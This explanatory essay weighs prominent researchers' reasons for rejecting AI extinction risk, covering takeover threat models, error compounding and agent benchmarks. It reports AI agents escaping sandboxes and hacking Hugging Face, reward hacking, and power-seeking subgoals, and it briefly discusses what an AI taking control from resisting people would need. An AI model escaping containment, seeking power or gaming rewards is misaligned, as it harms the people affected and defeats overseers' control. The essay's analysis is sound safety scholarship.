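# Why prominent machine learning researchers reject AI extinction risk: their stated reasons and whether those reasons drive the disagreement

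## Who are the skeptics, and what do they deny?

Extinction risk from AI is the chance that artificial intelligence causes the death of all humans. Machine learning researchers, who build systems that learn from data, disagree sharply about how large that chance is. Worried researchers think it is large enough to act on now, while skeptics think it is close to zero or that acting on it now would be a waste. Several of the best-known skeptics still worry a good deal about cyberattacks, lost jobs or AI weapons.

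Yann LeCun is the most prominent skeptic. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the neural network technology behind today's AI. In an interview that Fortune published on October 1, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he said he does not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In the article itself, he uses the headline's phrase "zero concerns" about the year's incidents with rogue AI agents. Forlini notes that he is the only one of the three prizewinners who is not deeply concerned about the risks of AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. When a television interviewer asked him in September 2026 about an Anthropic researcher's estimate that AI has a greater than 10 percent chance of wiping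 out humanity within a decade, he called it "not unreasonable", according to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. LeCun and Hinton won the same prize for the same line of work, so a lack of technical knowledge on one side is a poor explanation for their disagreement.

### The argument for extinction risk

Worried researchers put their case in different ways, but it usually runs through four steps:

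1. People build very capable AI, which matches or beats humans at most mental work.
2. This AI acts as an agent: it chooses actions over many steps to bring about a result.
3. Its goals lead it to seek power against human interests.
4. People fail to notice this, or fail to correct it, in time.

The kind of AI described in step 1 has several names. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most mental tasks, though definitions differ, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability. Much of the current dispute concerns language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text.

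Training starts with a very large body of writing. The model reads a stretch of it and assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that might come next. The training program then computes an error, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the word that came next. If that probability was 0.2, the error is about 1.6; if it was 0.8, the error is about 0.2. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation, LeCun and Google executive Manyika (2026) describe what usually follows. Experts write good answers, and the model trains on those. Then the model produces many answers, people rate them, and a further round of training adjusts the parameters to make answers like the highly rated ones more likely. For computer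 programs and mathematical proofs, a machine can check the answers instead.

At each stage, engineers train the model to improve some quantity, called the objective. They reward behavior rather than writing goals directly into the model, and then have to find out what it has learned. This is one reason worried researchers doubt that the model's goals will turn out as intended.

On its own, a language model only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools. The model writes a command, other software runs it and returns the result to the model as more text, and the cycle repeats until the task ends.

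Most newcomers find the argument's step from goals to power far-fetched. Hinton's version of this step involves no malice. He said in September 2026 that present systems mainly try to achieve whatever goal people give them. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports his warning that even without a bad actor, an AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people". This reasoning rests on a thesis that philosophers call instrumental convergence, which holds that very different goals give an agent the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources, because those help with nearly any goal.

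Paul Christiano once led OpenAI's work on alignment (making an AI's goals match what people intend) and joined the company's board in September 2026. He expects that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, they will permanently lose control of it, and then "most people could die" (quoted in Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). That outcome would be an existential catastrophe, a term that covers extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, but it would not be extinction if some people survived. Public debate often confuses the probability of existential catastrophe with the probability of extinction.

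Since the argument needs every step, its probability is a product:

P(extinction by this route) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1 to 3) × P(everyone dies given 1 to 4)

In an invented example, someone who assigns the five factors probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 arrives at 9 percent. Lowering only the chance of power-seeking, from 0.5 to 0.01, reduces the result to about 0.2 percent. Someone who has no decisive objection but puts 0.3 on every factor also arrives at about 0.2 percent. So a skeptic can get close to zero with one very strong reason or several moderate ones.

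The second way is easy to misuse, though, because every factor after the first already assumes that very capable AI exists. A doubt based on the weakness of today's models can lower the first number but not the later ones.

### Where the four reasons strike

Skeptics give four main reasons, and between them they touch every step.

The objection that "general intelligence" is a confused idea disputes the premise that very capable AI can be built. LeCun holds that human intelligence is itself specialized, a set of abilities that evolved because they were useful to one species. Otherwise, he tells Manyika, a $30 gadget could not beat people at chess. He adds that no system can be good at every problem. Yet in the same conversation he says there is "no question in my mind" that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, so he accepts this premise of the argument for extinction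 risk. He disputes the word "general" and the belief that enlarging today's language models will be enough.

Skeptics dispute the step about agency, saying that language models are not agents, or not in the sense that matters. LeCun bases his version of this objection on what he calls a world model, an internal model that predicts how a possible action would change the present state of the world. A system with a world model can try out actions in advance and pick a sequence that leads to its target. He said in a lecture, reported by Brown University (2026) in April, that almost none of the systems people now call "agentic" can predict the outcome of their actions, and that acting without such predictions "might be dangerous". His objection is therefore a reason to doubt that an AI could patiently out-plan humanity, but much less of a reason to doubt that one could do damage by mistake.

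LeCun's claim that AI cannot plan will also hold only for a limited time if his own work succeeds. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that LeCun's company, AMI Labs, builds world models for industry. If the company succeeds, its machines will plan, and his confidence will have to rest on his other reasons.

One of those is that intelligence brings no drive to dominate, meaning no desire for dominance for its own sake. This contradicts the step about power. The fullest popular statement is *Don't Fear the Terminator*, which LeCun wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador for Scientific American in 2019. They argue that people associate intelligence with dominance because humans descend from often violent primates among whom cleverness helped in the struggle for rank. Natural selection gave animals their survival instinct, but AI did not go through it, so its intelligence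 can serve whatever goals people set. They point to elephants and orangutans, two of the cleverest animals, whose females do not seek dominance. Hinton's argument about subgoals is directed at this claim, because an agent that seeks power as a means to another goal needs no instinct for it.

The last reason is that engineers will fix problems as they appear, so people will correct a dangerous system in time. Andrew Ng, who helped launch the Google Brain research group, compares AI with aviation. In a speech in New Delhi in October 2026, he said that nobody controls airplanes perfectly, but that engineers repeatedly found and fixed faults until they could control airplanes "pretty well", and that AI is now in the middle of that process. NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026) reports the speech. LeCun made a similar comparison in Seoul on October 12. With proper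 safety standards, he said, developing AI is safer than building jets, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He also blames the 2026 incidents on poor design and oversight. Both men accuse AI companies of spreading fear for their own ends, but even if that is true, it would not refute any of the four steps.

### The people

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor belong with this group, although their position is of a different sort. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, and reject the view that it is something like a separate species. They mean this as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and a prescription for how to treat it. Five months later, they restated the thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), where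 they answer common misreadings and announce a book for 2027.

LeCun continued to argue his position through the autumn of 2026. On November 22 he disputed in a post on X that superintelligence had arrived, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). The table includes both this post and his remarks in Seoul six weeks earlier, because the post is about what AI can do and the remarks were about AI takeover.

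| Skeptic | Field | Employer or stake | Main reason | Latest statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Machine learning | Executive chairman of AMI Labs, which builds an alternative to language models; professor at New York University | Present AI lacks understanding of the world and cannot plan; intelligence brings no drive to dominate | November 22, 2026, on superintelligence, from NDTV; October 12, 2026, on AI takeover, from 박 |
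| Andrew Ng | Machine learning | Founder of DeepLearning.AI, co-founder of Coursera | Engineers find faults and fix them | October 2026, New Delhi, from NDTV Profit |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | Computer science | Princeton University; a book on their thesis due in 2027 | AI will not leap ahead suddenly, so people can respond as it develops | September 2025, from Narayanan and Kapoor |
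| Anthony Zador | Neuroscience | Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, when he wrote the essay | Intelligence brings no drive to dominate | 2019, from Scientific American |

LeCun and Ng both repeated their views after the rogue-agent incidents of 2026, so outdated information doesn't explain those views. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote before the incidents. Zador's essay is from 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so it isn't evidence of what he thinks now.

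In May 2026 Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, summarized the two Princeton researchers as placing AI in the same line as electricity, the car and the internet, without calling it boring or unimportant. Their opponents attribute stronger claims to them. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that debated both men, lists among their theses that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible" and that control, meaning limits on what an AI can do whatever its goals, is enough without alignment. On this account, which is in the opponents' words, the two researchers dispute both that very capable AI will arrive and that people will fail to contain it.

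### Cannot, not soon, not now

Skeptics and their critics often conflate three claims: that AI cannot cause human extinction, that it will not do so soon, and that the possibility is not worth acting on now. A person can hold any one of these without the other two.

Few people carefully defend the claim that AI extinction is impossible. Ng comes close when he calls talk of wiping out humanity "ridiculous" because "technology just doesn't work that way", as does LeCun when he calls an AI takeover science fiction. But LeCun's essay with Zador is less absolute than it sounds. The two men reply "It wouldn't" to the question of why a sentient AI would want to take over the world, but a few paragraphs later they call an accidental takeover only "unlikely" and mention "unknown unknowns". Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the research institute RAND, dismisses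 extinction forecasts as "prophecies" built on assumptions that nobody can test. Even so, he and his colleagues, who examined extinction by nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate change to the climate, wrote that such threats "cannot be ruled out", as Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) reports. They judged that all three routes would require human action and that anyone attempting them would face significant constraints. Their reasoning supports a low probability of extinction, but the columnist who cites them draws a stronger conclusion.

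LeCun's public remarks rely far more than his tone suggests on the claim that AI will not threaten humanity soon. In Seoul he called the threat science fiction, then immediately said that *current* AI is not smart enough to control humanity. The second statement, if true, suggests that any threat would come later, but it does not support the claim that the threat is science fiction.

LeCun's favorite evidence is the driverless car. Clubic's *IA : non, le bain de sang dans l'emploi n'aura pas lieu* summarizes an interview about jobs in which he said that AI smarter than people is still very far off, and recalled that Silicon Valley thought a decade ago that it had nearly solved driving. He used the example again in his November 22 post, after an Anthropic mathematician announced that the company's model Claude had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers,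 and Elon Musk declared that superintelligence was here. According to NDTV, LeCun answered that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, while machines with billions of hours of data still cannot drive everywhere unaided. This is a fair point about how inefficiently AI learns and how uneven its abilities are. It does not settle whether an AI must drive like a teenager before it can be dangerous, and someone who fears an agent skilled at hacking and persuasion would say that it need not.

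In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Gary Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of language models, tells readers not to worry about extinction by 2030, the date in a former Anthropic researcher's widely shared warning. He also says that AI already causes harm and carries many real risks. Because his denial is about 2030, a researcher who expects superintelligence in 2040 and worries that it will cause extinction could agree with all of this.

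The third denial is about priorities, and it is compatible with a risk well above zero. Ng makes it in a television interview, reported in Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*, when he grants that AI brings cybersecurity threats and asks the industry to work on "practical engineering problems". Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue for it, in a passage that Jotwell (2026), an online journal of legal reviews, reproduces. They write that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about how to prepare for an industrial world, but that any attempt to predict electricity or computers would have been futile. They see no use in looking further ahead than they have, and expect people to be better able to prepare for superintelligence if and when it comes.

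The two Princeton researchers openly assume that there will be no "fast takeoff", meaning a jump in a short time from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. Christiano fears that AI could cause such a jump by speeding up AI research. If the Princeton researchers are wrong about the speed, waiting for a clearer view could use up the time available to prepare, even if they are right that AI has so far behaved like other technologies.

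## Are language models agents?

Skeptics who deny that language models are agents may mean that the models have no goals of their own, that they cannot plan, or that they do not act in the world. People often switch between these claims, although the evidence relevant to each is quite different.

LeCun makes all three claims in some form. He came closest to the claim about goals when discussing the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He told Forlini that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed leaky sandboxes, the closed-off computing environments that should have contained them. He was blunter about planning in March 2024, saying that language models "certainly can't plan", according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. On action, he said at Davos in January 2026 that systems able to pass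 the bar exam and write code still "don't really deal with the real world", as Kahn reported in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (2026).

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who specializes in planning, also supports the claim about planning. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue that a language model cannot make or check a plan by itself. Their subject is planning rather than extinction, and they think the models are very useful as a source of ideas. They also worry about the rush into agents, because they think acting without the ability to plan is likely to end badly.

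The argument for extinction risk requires only a system that chooses actions over many steps to bring about a result. If language models could never plan, or could never act, the argument would not apply to them. Lacking goals of their own would weaken the argument much less, because a system can pursue a goal that someone gives it. Hinton's warning about subgoals concerns that kind of system.

### Why errors should pile up

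LeCun has a mathematical reason to doubt that language models can manage long chains of steps. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and reads its own output back before it writes the next. Researchers call this autoregressive generation. In posts that the web page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, LeCun lets e stand for the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is right only if every token stays inside, so the probabilities multiply:

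P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

At an error rate of 1 percent per token, a 100-token answer is correct 37 percent of the time, and a 1,000-token answer is correct 0.004 percent of the time. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of a correct answer falls to one half at about 70 tokens when the error rate is 1 percent, and at about 700 tokens when it is 0.1 percent.

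LeCun grants that better training lowers e. But any value above zero gives the same curve, stretched out, so he concludes that the solution must be a different kind of system. In September 2025 he was still telling an audience that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. Coveney and Succi (2025) take a similar position on different grounds in *The wall confronting large language models*. They argue that the known relationship between a model's size and its performance makes it intractable to raise reliability to scientific standards, and that the mechanism behind the models' learning power may also cause errors to accumulate.

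The algebra is correct, but Miranda points out that it depends on three assumptions: every token has the same chance of error, errors are independent, and a wrong answer is never corrected. LeCun himself said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that independence was "a very strong assumption".

Equal risk is the easiest of these to give up, since grammar and the preceding text leave little choice about most tokens. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) separates a small number k of key tokens, at which an answer can really go wrong, from the rest, whose error rate falls toward zero as context builds up:

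P(correct) = (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_rest)^(n − k)

Suppose a 1,000-token answer contains 20 key tokens, each with a 1 percent chance of error, and the other tokens are never wrong. The answer then has an 82 percent chance of being right. This argument works only if the number of key tokens grows much more slowly than the total number of tokens, as the paper assumes. That may not be true of a task where nearly every step is a real decision.

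### What repair changes

The assumption that errors are permanent matters more. Suppose each step still goes wrong 1 percent of the time, but the system repairs 99 percent of its errors before they do damage. Then only one step in 10,000 causes a permanent error, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps without one is 0.9999^1000, or about 90 percent. The table keeps the error rate at 1 percent and varies the share of errors that the system repairs.

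| Share of errors repaired | Success at 100 steps | Success at 1,000 steps | Success at 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 90% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Each additional 9 in the per-step success rate makes the manageable task ten times longer. The chance of success still falls toward zero as tasks get longer, so LeCun's argument supports the weaker claim that such a system is unreliable beyond some length. But the algebra doesn't show whether that length is a page of text or a year of work.

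If the system can also correct earlier mistakes, its chance of success need not fall to zero as the task gets longer. Let e be the chance that a correct state becomes incorrect in one step, and r the chance that an incorrect state becomes correct again. Over many steps these changes balance, and the probability of being in a correct state settles at r/(r + e). If e is 1 percent and r is 50 percent, that probability is about 98 percent, however long the task. *Faith and Fate* (2023) uses a bound of this form to support the opposite conclusion, because recovery in that paper happens only by luck. Such luck is rare, and if r is 0.01 percent, the probability settles at about 1 percent.

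These sums also leave out complications in repair. A model that has written down a wrong subtotal then uses it as if it were correct, so one error can make the next more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple formula for this, in which the failure probability at step t is roughly q(1 + c)^(t − 1). Here q is the failure probability when every earlier step is correct, and c is the influence of earlier errors. If both are 1 percent, the failure probability reaches 2.7 percent by step 100. The paper offers the formula as an intuition and does not fit it to data.

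*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which concerns software that writes control policies for robots, accounts for the chance that a round of correction fixes a faulty part and the chance that it breaks a working one. If those chances are 50 and 10 percent, the share of faulty parts settles at about 17 percent, because at that point each round breaks as many parts as it fixes, on average.

Kambhampati's group tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could find its own errors, using a puzzle in which a solver colors the points of a network so that no two linked points share a color. GPT-4 was no better at checking colorings than at producing them. When it criticized its own answers over several rounds, the results got worse, because it failed to recognize correct colorings it had already found and moved on to wrong ones. A model like that could not have come near a 99 percent repair rate by itself. Kambhampati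 and colleagues propose pairing the model with a separate, reliable program. The model guesses a plan, the program checks it and returns criticism, and the two continue until a plan passes.

### How a text predictor becomes an agent

Developers now run language models in a similar way, using software called a scaffold that gives the model tools and manages the loop between model and tools. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do on their own, describes this set-up in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

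When a user asks for a bug fix, the scaffold puts the request and a description of the available tools into the model's input. The model writes a command that opens a file, and the scaffold runs the command and adds the file's contents to the input. Next the model writes a change to the program and a command that runs the program's tests. If a test fails, the scaffold adds the error message to the input, and the model's next output takes it into account. The model doesn't have to judge whether its code is right, because it receives the results of running it.

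The growing record in the input also serves as memory. When it gets too long, the scaffold can replace it with a summary, or the model can write notes to a file and read them later. This is a clumsy substitute for the persistent memory that LeCun says language models lack, but it lets an agent resume work it started the day before.

Training can also strengthen a model's habit of checking its work and trying again. A model that has only learned to predict text has mostly seen finished work, from which the writers had already removed their mistakes. Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that nobody should expect useful self-criticism from a model unless it had trained on corrections as well as correct answers. Reinforcement learning on whole tasks can provide the corrections. The model attempts a task many times, a program checks the final result, and training makes the choices in successful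 attempts more likely. LeCun and Manyika discuss the same principle in board games, where a player learns only at the end whether the moves were good, and training must then assign credit to each move. If only the final result counts, an attempt that goes wrong halfway and recovers gets the same reward as a flawless one, so training can reinforce the steps that led to the recovery.

The model inside the loop still predicts tokens. LeCun and Adam Brown, a physicist and researcher at Google, debated how much that limits it. According to The Decoder, Brown compared token prediction to biological evolution, in which the simple rule of maximizing offspring led to complex abilities. The comparison shows that a simple training rule does not rule out planning, but it gives no reason to think that token prediction produces it.

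LeCun recently told Manyika that a "pure" language model does no search, and that systems which generate many candidate answers and pick the best are no longer pure. He grants that these systems do search, in "a very primitive form". The distinction matters for research, since LeCun thinks a system should search among abstract representations rather than strings of words. It matters much less for judging danger, because companies release the whole system rather than the language model alone.

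### How well do these agents plan?

Kambhampati's group built PlanBench, a set of planning problems, in 2022. Many come from Blocksworld, in which a planner rearranges stacks of blocks, one block at a time, into a target pattern. On average, only about 12 percent of GPT-4's plans could run without errors and reach the goal. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, solved 356 of 600 plain Blocksworld problems without a worked example. But when the researchers disguised the names of the objects and actions without changing the logic of the problems, it solved none of the 600. An ordinary planning program does equally well on both versions. The researchers inferred that the models were recalling something like plans they had seen before, and the drop is hard to explain any other way.

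In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati called its gain on PlanBench "a quantum improvement", but noted that it was far from solving the whole benchmark. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), the same group treated o1 as apparently a new class of model, a "large reasoning model", and reopened the question of whether models in that class can plan. Within months of publishing their earlier verdict, the best-known critics of planning in language models had stopped treating it as final.

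Long reasoning also weakens another of LeCun's objections from 2024, that a model uses the same amount of computation on every token, whether the question is easy or impossible. As he said, the total grows with the number of tokens, so a model that writes more before answering a hard question uses more computation on it.

These planning results describe models that are now two years old, and newer evidence comes from longer, more practical tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a METR paper, introduced the 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human expert when an AI agent has a 50 percent chance of completing it. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to do the work and takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. It runs each agent six times on each task, fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human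 time, and finds where the curve crosses 50 percent. The horizon therefore measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents typically finish several times faster than people do.

In that paper, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) then re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. METR published that figure before a March 2026 correction that lowered some recent values by up to 20 percent. It later estimated horizons of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it added in May 2026. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

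LeCun's formula allows a horizon of any length if e is small enough. The measurements show how fast the effective error rate has fallen. If failures came at a constant rate per minute of human work, a horizon of 110 minutes would imply a rate of 0.63 percent per minute, and a horizon of 16 hours would imply 0.07 percent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a greater ability to adapt to mistakes, and the formula does not account for such adaptation.

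If the failure rate is constant, an agent that succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks would succeed 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes. METR does not report a 99 percent horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

The failure rate is probably not constant, though. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range that included its estimate of the model's horizon at the time, about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task were a coin flip, six successes in six runs would occur less than 2 percent of the time. GPT-5's failures were therefore concentrated in particular tasks, which a single error rate for all tasks cannot explain. This also means that some of an agent's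 failures will persist when it is run again.

The tasks are narrow. They come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people who set the human times were skilled but new to each project, so a 2-hour task is closer to what a freelancer could do in two hours than to what an employee who knows the code could do. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their performance drops substantially when METR scores the work as a whole rather than by an algorithm. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving, LeCun's favorite example, though the data were often less robust. METR found similar exponential growth in other domains, but the time horizons themselves were very different in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable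 work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

Agents have advanced furthest in fields where answers are easy to check, and LeCun's remarks in Seoul in October 2026 fit this pattern. According to 박, he said that today's AI mostly replays knowledge that people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. In both fields, a machine can check the answers.

That suggests the claim that language models cannot plan still holds for tasks they cannot solve by trial and error. An agent that can run its program fifty times has little need to predict what the program will do, because it can observe the result. Prediction matters more when each attempt is expensive or irreversible. An AI trying to take control from people who would resist could not undo a mistake that alerted them, and no automatic test could confirm beforehand that its plan would work. This is a serious reason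 to doubt that today's models could take control. It is a weaker reason to doubt that their successors could, and developers can build simulators in which agents practice.

There is less room to dispute that language models can act. An agent that runs commands on a computer acts in the world through that computer, and LeCun does not dispute that OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems. He uses "real world" to mean the physical world, since he was explaining why there are no domestic robots and no cars that can drive themselves everywhere. An AI without a body would need people or existing machines to do physical work for it. That rules out some routes to catastrophe, or at least makes them harder, but the system can still do more than produce text.

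### Whose goals?

Time horizons cannot show whether language models have goals of their own. In METR's tests, a person sets the task and METR records whether the agent completes it, so an agent that cared about the result would get the same score as one that merely followed instructions.

"Goals of its own" is also ambiguous. It may mean that a system wants something for its own sake, as an animal wants food, and success at debugging is no evidence of that either way. Or it may mean a steady tendency to bring about some result that nobody requested. This second kind of goal would show in behavior, and METR's reviewers have to check for something close to it when they look for "reward hacks", runs in which an agent earns the score by a route the testers did not intend. An agent rewarded for scores in training may learn to pursue scores rather than the work they are meant to measure. It would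 then have a goal in the practical sense, although neither its user nor its developer chose it. Experiments in which researchers threaten to shut a model down are far more direct evidence about whether models have goals of their own than time horizons are.

LeCun's comment on Hugging Face is less reassuring than he intends. He says the agents did exactly what people had asked, but also that they were supposed to stay in their sandboxes. If both are true, the agents broke a limit while pursuing a goal that people had given them. Hinton expects subgoals to lead to this behavior, which doesn't require agents to have goals of their own. LeCun concludes that OpenAI should have built better sandboxes. That may be right, but it is an argument about containment that would apply equally if the agents did have their own goals.

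### The planner that LeCun wants to build

The core of the machine that LeCun wants to build is the world model. In symbols, it predicts the next state of the world from the present state, s(t), and a possible action, a(t):

s(t + 1) = f(s(t), a(t))

Someone then specifies a target by defining a score that is low when the predicted state is close to what the person wants. Planning means searching for the sequence of actions with the lowest score.

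The difficult part is learning f. LeCun told the Lex Fridman Podcast that his colleagues had spent about ten years trying to train systems to predict video in full detail, without success. If a camera pans across a room, a system may predict that there will be a wall, but it cannot predict the painting on the wall or the texture of the carpet. His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One part turns the scene into an abstract description that omits unpredictable detail, and another predicts how that description will change. In the version he describes to Manyika, layers of such models would let a machine plan at several scales, with higher layers omitting more detail and predicting further ahead.

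LeCun doubts that text alone can teach a machine all this. He estimates that a large language model trains on about 2 × 10^13 bytes of text, which a person would need 170,000 years to read. By the same estimate, a four-year-old has taken in around 10^15 bytes through the eyes in about 16,000 waking hours, some fifty times as much. Fridman objected that language is already highly compressed and that people's writing implicitly contains a great deal about the physical world. Counting bytes can't settle that disagreement, since much of what reaches the eye repeats what was there a moment earlier. LeCun has better evidence in the practical observation that language models can write legal essays while no robot can clear the table the way a ten-year-old can.

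If he is right about all of it, his planner would be an agent by design, and a purer example of one than any language model. He said at Davos that he could not imagine building agentic systems that were unable to predict the consequences of their actions. The claim that language models are not agents is therefore a reason for calm only about today's models. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) describes his quarrel with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in similar terms, as a disagreement about both the danger and the technology that is supposed to lead to it.

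How long these limits will last is uncertain. In 2024 LeCun expected the necessary pieces to take "at least a decade and probably much more". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also thinks today's systems need better planning, among other things, yet Kahn reports that he gives a 50 percent chance of AGI within the decade. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all human cognitive abilities.

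LeCun thinks that people cannot control language models but could control the machines he wants to build, which plan toward an objective. Language models produce whatever their training makes likely, and there will always be prompts that the training did not cover. He has softened this view lately, saying in Seoul that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. A planning system, by contrast, has to satisfy its objective, and its designers can write guardrails into it, such as obeying people and not hurting them. He told Fridman that this would not be simple, that some guardrails would turn out wrong, and that engineers would correct them as the machines gradually improved.

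This argument has some merit, because LeCun's designers would state the goal themselves instead of having to find out what training had produced. But they would have to state it in terms of the system's learned description of the world, so a guardrail against hurting people would work only as well as the system's learned ability to recognize a person being hurt. A thorough search will also find any sequence of actions that serves the stated goal, and if instrumental convergence is right, for many goals that will include seeking power. LeCun's answer is that intelligence brings no drive to dominate.

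## Does general intelligence exist, and does the risk depend on it?

Warnings about AI takeover usually describe a machine with general intelligence, able to work on almost any problem. LeCun thinks the idea makes no sense. On a podcast in December 2025, he said there is "no such thing as general intelligence" and that people who use the term mean human-level intelligence, which he considers highly specialized. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports.

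Hassabis accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined in 2007 as the ability to achieve goals in every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. Hassabis means something more modest by "general". He argued that the brain's design could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He compared the brain to a Turing machine, an idealized computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any calculation a real computer can. He granted that a finite system must specialize to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from.

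The two men also interpreted the example of chess in opposite ways. LeCun said that humans "suck" at chess because they lack the memory to explore enough sequences of moves. Hassabis found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

Much of this disagreement is about what a word means. Both men accept that no finite mind can do everything and that people can learn a great deal. LeCun has never denied that machines could match humans, and *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence* (Currin, 2024) describes a lecture he gave at Columbia University on how they might do it. Hassabis said at Davos, a month after the exchange, that today's systems are "nowhere near" AGI (Fortune, 2026). But LeCun also has a mathematical argument, which some people take to show that a machine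 able to overpower humanity is impossible.

### Counting what a brain cannot learn

In AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, a clip from an older interview with Fridman, LeCun offers a "quasi-mathematical demonstration" that people are specialists. About a million nerve fibers run from each eye to the brain. Suppose each fiber is either on or off, and the brain must learn a rule that labels each pattern of signals yes or no. LeCun asks how many such rules there are.

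Three fibers have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible on/off patterns, and a rule assigns yes or no to each. "Yes if at least two fibers are on" is one rule, and "yes if only the first is on" is another. Since each of the 8 patterns can get either answer, there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. For n fibers there are 2^(2^n), which grows very quickly with n.

| Inputs (n) | Possible patterns (2^n) | Possible rules (2^(2^n)) |
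|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 10^308 |
| 1,000,000 | about 10^301,030 | 2 to the power of about 10^301,030 |

Ten inputs already allow far more rules than there are atoms in the observable universe (an estimated 10^80).

A memory of B bits can be in at most 2^B states, so it can hold at most 2^B different rules, one at a time. To be able to learn every rule on n inputs, a brain needs at least 2^n bits. A brain with 10^15 bits, a generous round number chosen for the example, would have enough memory for 49 inputs but not for 50, and vision involves a million. So LeCun is right that the brain can compute only "a tiny sliver" of the possibilities.

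The same calculation applies to every finite computer, though, so it can't show that AI will be any more or less limited than people. Nearly all the rules that a brain misses have no pattern, so the shortest way to state one is to list its answer to every input. Such rules are useless, including for breaking into a computer or winning an election. LeCun makes a similar point in the clip when he compares them to the positions of the molecules in a gas, which people ignore and experience only as heat.

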